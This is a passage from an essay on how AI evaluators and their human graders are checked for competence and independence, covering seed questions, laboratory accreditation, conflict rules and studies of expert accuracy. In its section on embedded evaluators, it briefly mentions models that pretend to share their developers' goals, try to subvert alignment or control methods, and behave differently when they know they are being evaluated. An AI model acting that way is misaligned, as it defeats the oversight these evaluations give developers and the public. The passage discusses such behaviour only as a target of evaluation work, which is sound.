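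These methods work when people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but they fail badly when people make the same one. Suppose ten graders review 20 protocols, five of which contain a routine-looking step that would ruin the experiment. Nine graders learned the same faulty rule of thumb and miss all five. The tenth catches them all, and everyone is right about the other 15. A method based on agreement would rate the nine as 100% accurate and the tenth as 75% accurate, when the true figures are the reverse.

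Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve this. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) took pairs of people and chose the more confident person's answer to each question. These answers were generally more accurate than those of the better individual in the pair, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how widely people share an answer, and only indirectly whether it is true.

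Forecasting researchers have their own method for questions that may never resolve, which is to score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021), people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) suggests using the method alongside ordinary accuracy scores for subjects such as long-range scenarios. The experiment is encouraging, but if all the forecasters on a panel share an error, they can score well by predicting that error.

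All of these methods can catch a careless grader cheaply, but an evaluator needs at least some answers from outside the panel to detect an error that the whole panel shares.

### Tests that AI researchers already use

Some AI researchers do test the people they hire. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, is a set of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and medicine. It drew on more than 1,000 experts, all with at least three years of practical experience. Each had to take a proficiency exam in their own field and then do a trial task under the same instructions as the real project. At least one senior annotator reviewed the trial and accepted it, sent it back for revision or rejected it.

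The trial is the better test because it uses the work people will go on to do. But the description of the recruitment process gives no examination questions, pass mark or pass rate, so readers can't tell how demanding it was. Passing on a second attempt, after a senior colleague has pointed out the problems, is also different evidence of competence from passing unaided.

Other projects publish more numbers. *D2VBench* (2026), which tests how models handle everyday value dilemmas, required annotators to score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book exam and then agree with the official answers on 50 practice items with a kappa above 0.75. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) required question writers to score 95% on tasks with known answers before they started, and then audited 10% of their work.

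Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 32 annotators before they classified papers for *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents before they answer. The test had 100 items and a pass mark of 95%, and all 32 annotators passed, with scores from 95% to 98%. Everyone who took the test for *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which had people label the sentiment of comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, also passed.

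Three other projects had different results. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested whether its annotators could recognise faulty questions and risky tutoring. *AgenticVBench* (2026) recruited video professionals, and *SongBench* (2026) recruited people to rate songs.

| Project | Who took the test | Requirement | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 32 trained annotators | 95 of 100 items | 32 |
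| *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* | 14 annotators | Kappa of at least 0.65 | 14 |
| *SafeTutors* | 3 PhD-level annotators | 8 of 10 items | 3 |
| *SafeTutors* | 7 undergraduates | 8 of 10 items | 6 |
| *SafeTutors* | 33 crowd workers | About 8 of 10 items | 24 |
| *AgenticVBench* | About 50 video professionals | Portfolio, interview and calibration exercise | 20 |
| *SongBench* | 29 people with professional music backgrounds | Ranking test, then agreement with four elite experts | 10 |

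It is odd that people who labelled comments about an uprising had to pass a harder skill test than any Anthropic describes for the biologists who judge its models' weapons plans.

### What a test that nobody fails can show

A perfect pass rate could mean that the annotators were excellent or that the test was easy. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that all 32 annotators scored between 95 and 98, a much narrower range than chance would normally produce. If each annotator had an independent 97% chance of getting each item right, about one in twelve would score below 95 on the first attempt, and the odds against all 32 scoring between 95 and 98 would be about 30,000 to 1. Perhaps nearly everyone found most of the items easy and missed the same few. Retakes or coaching could also explain the pattern. Outsiders can't check, because the raw results are confidential and the paper reports them only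 as "coordinator attestations".

The real papers were harder to classify. Two people classified each paper independently, and they agreed only 74.3% of the time (kappa 0.546) on one question about how a study's evidence related to copyright. If that question has one right answer, at least one of them was wrong in every disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 13%, compared with about 3% on the test. Their agreement was much higher on the survey's main question (kappa 0.867).

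The test may still have been worth giving. It shows that everyone had read the instructions and could apply them to clear cases, and it may have put off people who didn't intend to make an effort. But it gives no reason to trust one annotator more than another, and little evidence of how well annotators handle difficult cases, which are the reason for hiring experts.

An organiser can learn more by giving the same test to people who ought to fail it. If undergraduates do as well as virologists, the test isn't measuring expertise in virology. *SafeTutors* comes close to doing this: all three of its PhD-level annotators passed their test, while nine of its 33 crowd workers failed a similar one. But three people are too few to conclude much from, and ten items are too few to keep out guessers, since someone guessing at random on ten two-option questions will get eight or more right about one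 time in 18.

*SongBench* tested candidates who all had professional backgrounds and kept the ten who agreed most closely with four elite experts and distinguished most sharply between good and bad songs. This is a much more informative test than one that everybody passes, but it also selects people who share the four experts' tastes, including any mistaken ones. That may be acceptable in music, though in biology it would be better to take the answers from experiments.

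*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* describes a partial remedy for an easy entrance test. The organisers mixed comments with known labels into the ordinary work at a rate of 2%, and anyone whose agreement with those labels fell too low had to stop, retrain and qualify again. Someone who labelled 500 comments would meet about ten of these checks without knowing which they were. The checks catch people who pass the entrance test but later stop concentrating.

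Seed questions are rarer where experts estimate the risks of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives its experts "simple calibration exercises" to prepare them for making estimates. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), calls calibration against ground truth a "key unresolved challenge". *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found the weights most useful when some models were unreliable only in certain subjects. The same is probably true of people. A reporting standard could help, but the item on human graders in McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers their qualifications, number and recruitment, all of which a developer can report without having checked whether the graders were right.

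### A seed set for biology graders

Evaluators who don't want to show hazardous questions to applicants could test much of the same skill with harmless material. Hanea and Nane describe a panel estimating the effects of a parasite on an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. There were no data on that combination, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in a different oyster, and a related parasite in the same oyster. A biosecurity evaluator could likewise test the same kind of judgment with questions about a harmless organism.

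Suppose graders must decide whether laboratory plans written by a model would work. The seed set could consist of 20 plans for ordinary procedures, such as putting a plasmid into a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, purifying a fluorescent protein, or copying a gene from a houseplant. A partner laboratory would carry out each plan several times, so that the answer key is based on actual results rather than another expert's predictions.

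About half the plans should fail, and the graders shouldn't know how many. Some would fail because of one altered step, such as a wrong temperature or a missing antibiotic. Some of the working plans should use an unusual but sound method, to catch graders who reject anything their own laboratory doesn't do. A language model should write up all 20 in the same fluent style, because the graders will have to spot errors in equally fluent writing during the real evaluation.

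For each plan, the grader states the probability that it will work and names the step most likely to make it fail. The organiser can then calculate a Brier score and the share of planted faults that the grader found. The organiser could also reword four of the plans and present them again later to check the grader's consistency. At 15 minutes a plan, this would take six hours and cost about $280 per grader at the $46 an hour that *SciPredict* paid its experts.

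Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should have exactly the same format as the real questions, since skill at one kind of judgment may not transfer to another. So if the panel will also estimate quantities, it needs a separate set of at least 15 seeds about quantities, such as colony counts or protein yields, answered with the usual three quantiles.

The experiments should come from several laboratories. If one bad batch of cells lowered the yield in ten experiments, every grader would overestimate all ten and look badly calibrated because of a single accident. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which links between seed questions (those with known answers) could make Cooke's method wrongly fail up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried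 only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

The answers also have to be hard to find, which is a problem for reusing existing benchmarks of ordinary laboratory work. When OpenAI uses one such benchmark, ProtocolQA, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it has to block models from websites such as protocols.io to stop them from cheating, and a grader at home can visit the same sites. General-knowledge questions make poor seeds even when nobody looks them up because, as Colson and Cooke report, experts do no better on them than other people.

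Experiments that the laboratory has not yet run make safer test questions, because experts cannot look up the results. Hanea and Nane would let experts answer such questions without supervision, but want a facilitator present when the answers already exist. With current models, supervision seems wise in both cases, because an expert could ask a chatbot which experimental plans will fail.

A set of harmless questions can't test everything. Someone excellent at troubleshooting *E. coli* may know little about growing a human virus, so an evaluator would still need evidence of that specialist knowledge. Writing the seed questions also leaves fewer experts to test, since anyone who helps can't then take the test. But an evaluator could publish the whole set afterwards, as Hanea and Nane recommend, so that outsiders could judge its quality. It would then need a new set for the next panel, because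 the old questions would soon be in the models' training data.

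## The case for procedures and accredited organisations

Seed questions require an organisation to run the experiments behind them, keep the answers secret, and decide what happens to a grader who fails. Supporters of the third view think it is also better to check the organisation than the individual experts. Someone who reads a virology report will probably never meet the virologists, but an outside body can inspect how their employer trains them, reviews their work and deals with their mistakes.

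Good experts make mistakes, and a good procedure catches many of them. Suppose a grader overlooks the fatal flaw in 20% of flawed laboratory plans. If a second, equally fallible grader also checks every plan, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook the flaw in only 4% of the flawed plans. It would be hard to hire one person that reliable. Most of that gain disappears if the two graders tend to overlook the same flaws.

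Some assessment failures have little to do with anyone's skill. A grader may have ten minutes to mark a plan that needs an hour, or a marking scheme that two sensible people would read differently. A test of the grader's competence wouldn't reveal either problem, but an inspection of the organisation could.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor assesses which developer. The memo supports this by comparison with other industries, where drug companies can't certify their own drugs as safe and accredited outsiders audit the books of public companies. These comparisons mostly show why a company shouldn't assess its own work. They are less help in establishing that the outside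 assessor is competent, and laboratories are a better model for that.

### How laboratories do it

Testing laboratories have been accredited for decades. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers testing and calibration laboratories, including those that test drinking water or DNA evidence. A laboratory applies for accreditation in particular tests, so one accredited to measure lead in water can't claim accreditation for identifying drugs. It must show that each method works and estimate how uncertain the results are. It must also write down the education, training and skill that each job requires, authorise people for particular tasks, and keep monitoring their competence.

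An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, then sends assessors. They usually include a specialist in the relevant tests, who watches staff at work and traces finished reports back to the raw records. The laboratory has to correct any serious faults before it receives accreditation, and assessors continue to visit afterwards.

So accreditation, done properly, checks individuals as well as paperwork. Under the standard, a laboratory should also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, often through a proficiency test. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with the accepted value. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for the organisers, who must, for instance, make sure the samples are alike so that a laboratory can't fairly blame a poor result on its sample.

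For measurements, organisers commonly turn each result into a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ standard deviation set for the test

Suppose a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 11.2 gets a z-score of 2.4. By convention, a score within 2 of zero is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 away is a warning, and a score further from zero calls for action. The organiser often sets the standard deviation according to how much error it will tolerate, and so decides how far off a laboratory can be and still pass.

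A laboratory that knows it is handling a proficiency test may give the job to its best analyst and have a colleague double-check the result. Blind testing avoids this by disguising the test as ordinary work. Quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center prepare mock cases and submit them alongside real ones. They submitted 973 samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints, and the analysts recognised only 51 as tests. A blind case also tests the rest of the process, from the labelling of the evidence to the review of the final report.

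Blind cases let a laboratory estimate its error rate, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a grader judges n independent test cases without a mistake, the upper 95% confidence limit on her true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is about 14% for 20 cases and 3% for 100. To get the limit below 1%, she would need to judge 299 cases without a mistake.

Few experts will agree to 299 test cases, but an organisation with ten graders can reach 300 by planting 30 in each person's work. This is probably the best statistical argument for assessing organisations. But the pooled figure can hide a weak grader from people who rely on that grader's work. If nine graders never err and the tenth is wrong 20% of the time, the organisation's error rate is only 2%.

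When something goes wrong, ISO/IEC 17025 requires corrective action. The laboratory has to fix the result, look for the cause, check whether the same problem could have affected other work, change its procedures if necessary, and later confirm that the change worked. An AI evaluator whose grader passed a broken plan would have to recheck the other plans that grader had passed and find out whether the marking scheme was partly to blame. SecureBio promises to publish errata if it discovers errors in its reports, which covers some of these steps. It also holds back private test questions to check whether models have seen the other questions in advance, but its published principles include no comparable check on its human graders.

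Accreditation doesn't prevent every failure, but it gives an outside body a way to respond. Washington, D.C.'s public forensic laboratory was accredited when its firearms examiners wrongly linked cartridge cases from two killings to the same gun. The laboratory's own procedures did not catch the error. Outside experts working for prosecutors found it, and the accreditation body suspended the laboratory's accreditation in April 2021. Organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities have no established equivalent to this accreditation.

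Organisations that assess AI models could copy much of the laboratory system by mixing plans with known outcomes in with the others their graders receive. Comparing organisations would be harder, because hundreds of laboratories may measure lead in water but only a handful of organisations assess whether a model could help someone make a virus. The test material would also have to be harmless, like the *E. coli* plans suggested earlier for seed questions.

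### Independence is a different matter

An evaluator is independent if nobody with an interest in the result can reward them for a favourable finding or punish them for an unfavourable one. Independence and competence are separate qualities. A retired virologist with no ties to any developer may still pass half of the flawed plans she sees, and a researcher who catches every flaw may be negotiating for a job with the company whose model he is assessing.

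The two faults also need different remedies. Seed questions can reveal that the virologist misses errors, but the researcher will answer them honestly because no employer has a stake in the result. A disclosure form can reveal that he is in talks about a job, but it doesn't test the virologist's skill.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists methodological independence and extra expertise as separate benefits of bringing in outsiders. ISO/IEC 17025 likewise requires both impartiality and competence. Recent rules for AI evaluators are much more detailed about independence.

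### What the rules ask for

| Text | Status | What counts as competence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Mainly credentials |
| EU AI Office's scoring system | Proposal | Domain expertise and evaluation skills, to be scored |
| California's SB 813 | Law, with agency action due by 1 January 2028 | Demonstrated expertise, with the proof still to be settled |
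| California's AB 1405 | Law | Neither credentials nor skill among the reported standards |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Neither |
| UK assurance roadmap | Policy paper | Skills, through a planned framework |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard from evaluators | Neither |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess the systemic risks of their most capable models, and the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Under the code's safety chapter, developers identify risks partly by consulting internal and external experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For the teams that evaluate models, the code's appendix suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a published or widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. All of these are credentials, though having developed a widely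 used evaluation method is much closer to evidence of skill than a doctorate is.

The code also excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. A very strict definition of "qualified" could therefore give developers a reason to do without outside evaluators altogether, while a loose one lets in people who can't do the work.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, is now working on a definition. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what external organisations should have to show before they evaluate models. The resulting report, summarised in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, sets out the office's plan to score evaluators on qualification and independence. The office wants evaluators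 to have "domain expertise and the necessary evaluation skills for systemic risk assessment" and to be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

Naming evaluation skills separately from domain expertise is better than asking for "experts", because a good virologist may be a poor examiner. The office should also keep the scores for qualification and independence apart, because an evaluator could use financial independence to offset weak skills in a single total. Participants asked for clarifications on the scoring, including how to score financial and management independence. The European Commission had chosen them for their experience of high-quality evaluations and their "thought leadership", which is a credential. It took much the same approach to the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The regulation on EUR-Lex calls for "highly qualified" members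 with up-to-date expertise, appointed on objective criteria after a public call.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", which the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines by their "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". They must also have expertise in choosing the metrics and methods for the assessment. "Demonstrated expertise" is the most promising phrase in any of the texts, but an organisation could demonstrate it either by finding planted errors or by listing its past clients. The agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these organisations, with help from working groups.

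The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that was more specific about what happens to inadequate auditors. A commission would have set procedures for suspending or removing AI auditors on grounds including poor documentation, misleading reports, conflicts of interest, and conduct that called the auditor's "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question. This resembles the way a laboratory can lose accreditation, though it depends on somebody noticing the incompetence first. The summary of the enacted version does not mention the commission.

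The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it has standards for independence, transparency and integrity, but does not list competence among them. A public registry still helps clients find out who offers audits, but they may mistake registration for a sign of quality.

Developers' own proposals have the same gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a framework from Anthropic that would require developers to engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator". The four conditions that follow cover financial independence, access to information, publication and confidentiality, but not what would make the evaluator qualified.

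The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is shorter still at two pages. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The external auditor or evaluator has to assess whether the controls work in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could apparently meet this commitment by using either a specialist biosecurity laboratory or an accounting firm with no experience of virology. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding.

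The UK has paid more attention to the people who do the work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, though most of them presumably have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. It values the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimates that it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. The government that published the roadmap planned a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need, as groundwork for certifying them later, but it has since left office. Whether certification would test skill depends on what people would have to do to earn it.

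The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators whose members include SecureBio, publishes its own standard, AEF-1, or "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". SecureBio explains how it applies the standard under five headings: sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information. An organisation could satisfy all five even if its graders can't tell whether a protocol works.

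The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, does mention expertise. Its five conditions include using several organisations across different risk areas, each with "deep relevant technical expertise". Using several would help because outsiders could see where competent people disagree, and the letter asks companies to let evaluators publish such differences. But it does not say how to recognise deep expertise.

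Two broader efforts also leave the experts' competence unchecked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government institutes from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, has published best practice for third-party evaluators, but only for automated evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes that every evaluation report state who the auditors were, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. Readers could then judge the auditors' credentials, much as they could under the STREAM reporting standard, but they would not learn how well the auditors had performed on any task.

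NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by a US government agency, warns that evaluations presented as audits will need criteria for auditors as well as for audits. Rules for auditors may focus on independence because it is easier to write rules about than competence. A lawyer can draft a ban on owning shares without knowing any biology, but somebody has to write and mark a test of whether an evaluator can judge a virology plan.

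### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

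Anthropic lists expertise first among the things an evaluator needs, ahead of independence. It wants evaluators who are experts in assessing frontier models, which includes knowing how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share the goals its developers are training into it. This requirement suits the job better than requiring a degree would. As evidence of METR's expertise, Anthropic cites METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

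A developer can learn a lot about an evaluator's skill from a year of working together, probably more than from any résumé. But the developer will also have learned how difficult the evaluator tends to be, and outsiders can't tell whether skill or ease of working together influenced the choice. They know even less about the six individuals. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face may become one of the evaluators, but a repeatable test would let others check the result without trusting the person who ran it.

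METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much trust the arrangement can require. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed this and described the important redactions as far as it could. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on METR's judgement, which readers have to take largely on trust.

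OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

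Here too, the visible evidence of competence is a track record. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on stress-testing OpenAI's anti-scheming training and on how models behave when they know they are being evaluated. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a skill test for the evaluators who work in its offices, or an account of which others it considered. They may have had sensible reasons for their choices, since few organisations have this kind of experience and the only way to get it is to work with a developer.

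Commentators have complained mainly about access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the partners credible but concludes that the programme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised. Better access would not show whether evaluators are competent, though it would make competent ones more useful.

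### Who qualifies?

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation.

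A note above her article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements would probably be good for its business. She is still right about the accord. Its supporters can reply that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that the accord allows for its measures to become law. The signatories could define a qualified evaluator at one of those meetings, but the companies would then be writing the entry requirements for their own evaluators.

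Desai's argument also counts against relying on accreditation alone. She writes that an independent opinion is "only as credible as the people conducting the assessment", and that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She welcomes a new service that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly retesting of AI agents. But the retesting covers only the agents, and the assessors would need to be tested too. As with the laboratory that measures lead in water, accreditation to audit a company's management systems would be no evidence that someone can judge a plan for growing a virus.

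The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises a different worry, that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An accredited evaluator could carry out every step of such an audit competently and still learn little of importance. Defenders of procedures can fairly answer that this is an argument for better rules, but the quality of those rules also depends on experts whom somebody has to choose.

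### Gaps in the conflict rules

AEF-1 has met sharp criticism on independence, its main subject. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment question in its checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well, and *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months.

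He gives examples of both. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show that recent employment.

Bak-Coleman also points out that the standard bars the developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. He notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, though the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also argues that the standard is too lenient about family and friends, lets evaluators' donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with an evaluator's fear that it will lose future access if its report is harsh.

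AEF-1 does contain a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator could read as covering job talks. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks with Anthropic is METR's own disclosure, so METR did disclose them, even if the checklist didn't prompt it to. SecureBio adds its own conflict-of-interest policy and refuses funding that depends on its results. The AI Evaluator Forum also concedes that far more work is necessary, and in its letter it asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

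These replies are reasonable, but they mostly rely on evaluators to do more than the standard requires, and a standard should also work for less conscientious evaluators. Adding a question about the past four years would take one line. Other ties are harder to remove. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant this close to a client would probably have to withdraw, and that METR also has too few staff and only authority that Anthropic could revoke.

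Changing who pays would deal with some of these pressures. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers contribute to a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists wants would also assign the evaluators, so developers couldn't choose a lenient one. But a neutral body can still assign an incompetent evaluator unless its accreditation includes a real test of skill.

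Independence and competence can also conflict in a small field, because people often learn how frontier models fail by working for the companies that build them, and those companies want to hire the best evaluators. Banning everyone with a recent tie could exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that American cardiologists use when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI researcher could help design the tests and explain where they might mislead, while colleagues without such ties decide the report's conclusions. A large organisation could divide the work this way more easily than a team of six.

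## How well credentials predict the quality of judgment

Evaluators, their vendors and the EU's Code of Practice all rely on credentials at some point, but hardly anyone has tested whether credentials predict good judgment in AI assessment. Studies of ecologists, clinicians, employees and political forecasters have found that reputation and years of experience are poor predictors of who will be right. Qualifications close to the task and scores on tests of relevant knowledge are better predictors, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person.

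### Reputation and accuracy

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts know which of their colleagues will be right. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as public health, biosecurity and weed ecology. Participants ranged from near-beginners to people with up to 50 years of experience or more than 200 publications.

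Participants briefly described their careers to one another. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on a set of questions. They answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, with the correct answers taken from sources such as unpublished experimental results. After seeing the group's answers and, in most cases, discussing them, they answered again in private.

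People agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. The agreement was just as strong in groups of near-strangers, who rated each other after only an introduction of about a minute.

To measure accuracy, Burgman and colleagues placed each answer on a scale from 0 (the lowest value for that question) to 1 (the highest), and did the same with the true value. A person's error on a question was then:

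error = |log₁₀((1 + answer) ÷ (1 + true value))|

Suppose the answers run from 0 to 200 and the true value is 50. An answer of 100 scales to 0.5 and the true value to 0.25, which gives an error score of about 0.08. Scores range from 0 for a perfect answer to about 0.30 for the worst possible one. Because the score measures error, a negative correlation with peer ratings means that better-regarded people tended to be closer to the truth.

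| Workshop | People | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion | Size needed for statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 | 0.55 |
| Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 | 0.53 |

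None of the correlations was statistically significant, though the one for the risk analysts was very close after discussion. Burgman and colleagues conclude that reputation can't identify the accurate people and that only testing can.

This slightly overstates the results. After discussion, five of the six correlations favoured the better-regarded people, although one of the five was practically zero. Groups of 13 to 25 people are also too small to detect a moderate link reliably. With 20 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about one time in four. Pooling the six results after discussion gives a correlation of about −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.01. The workshop results are therefore consistent with reputation being either worthless or moderately useful.

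The scoring may also have hidden some differences. Five questions measure a person's accuracy only crudely, and one wild guess makes everyone else's errors look smaller. If one person in the example above had answered 2,000, the error for answering 100 would have shrunk from 0.08 to 0.01.

The workshops also provide more evidence about reputation than about degrees. The published results compare accuracy with the ratings participants gave, not with qualifications, and those ratings were clearly higher for people with higher qualifications in only two of the six groups.

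A later study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), compared accuracy with the credentials directly. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef and the number of days on which the water would exceed 28°C. They could check the predictions for only 13 of these, because officials changed how they counted stranded turtles, the subject of the fourteenth, partway through.

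The 41 participants who were professors or held doctorates did not clearly outperform the rest. Age, type of employer and previous work as an adviser on the reef also made no clear difference. People who rated themselves as specialists on a topic were hardly more accurate on it than people who didn't, and years of experience predicted accuracy no better.

Publishing was the exception. The 54 people who had written at least one technical report or scientific paper were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't, and their ranges typically contained two more of the 13 true values. Publishing more brought no further benefit, as one would expect if publication works as a minimum requirement. But Hemming and colleagues compared people on many characteristics, so a single difference like this could easily be due to chance.

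The clearest difference was by gender, which no organiser would select on. Women's 80% ranges typically contained the true value 81% of the time and men's only 61%, although the women's ranges were slightly wider. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts for the study. Nobody knows what share of reef scientists are men, so the nominations may reflect the field. Even so, the most accurate and best-calibrated people in the study were not among those their colleagues had recommended.

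Participants had two weeks to answer at home, and public data existed for many of the questions. Someone who can look up last year's water temperatures has less need for 20 years of experience working on the reef. That experience might have mattered more if participants had answered without access to such data.

### Qualifications, years of work and examination scores

A narrower qualification predicted accuracy better in Germany. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) showed 481 clinicians 30 photographs of chronic wounds and asked whether prolonged contact with fluid had softened the tissue. Clinicians with a wound-care certificate or specialist training in dermatology were right 85.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the others.

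Years of work had no detectable effect on accuracy once Kücking and colleagues adjusted for qualification, self-confidence, age and other factors, whereas people with the qualification were still right about 8 percentage points more often. Before these adjustments, people with more than five years' experience were right 80.4% of the time, against 73.1% for those with less.

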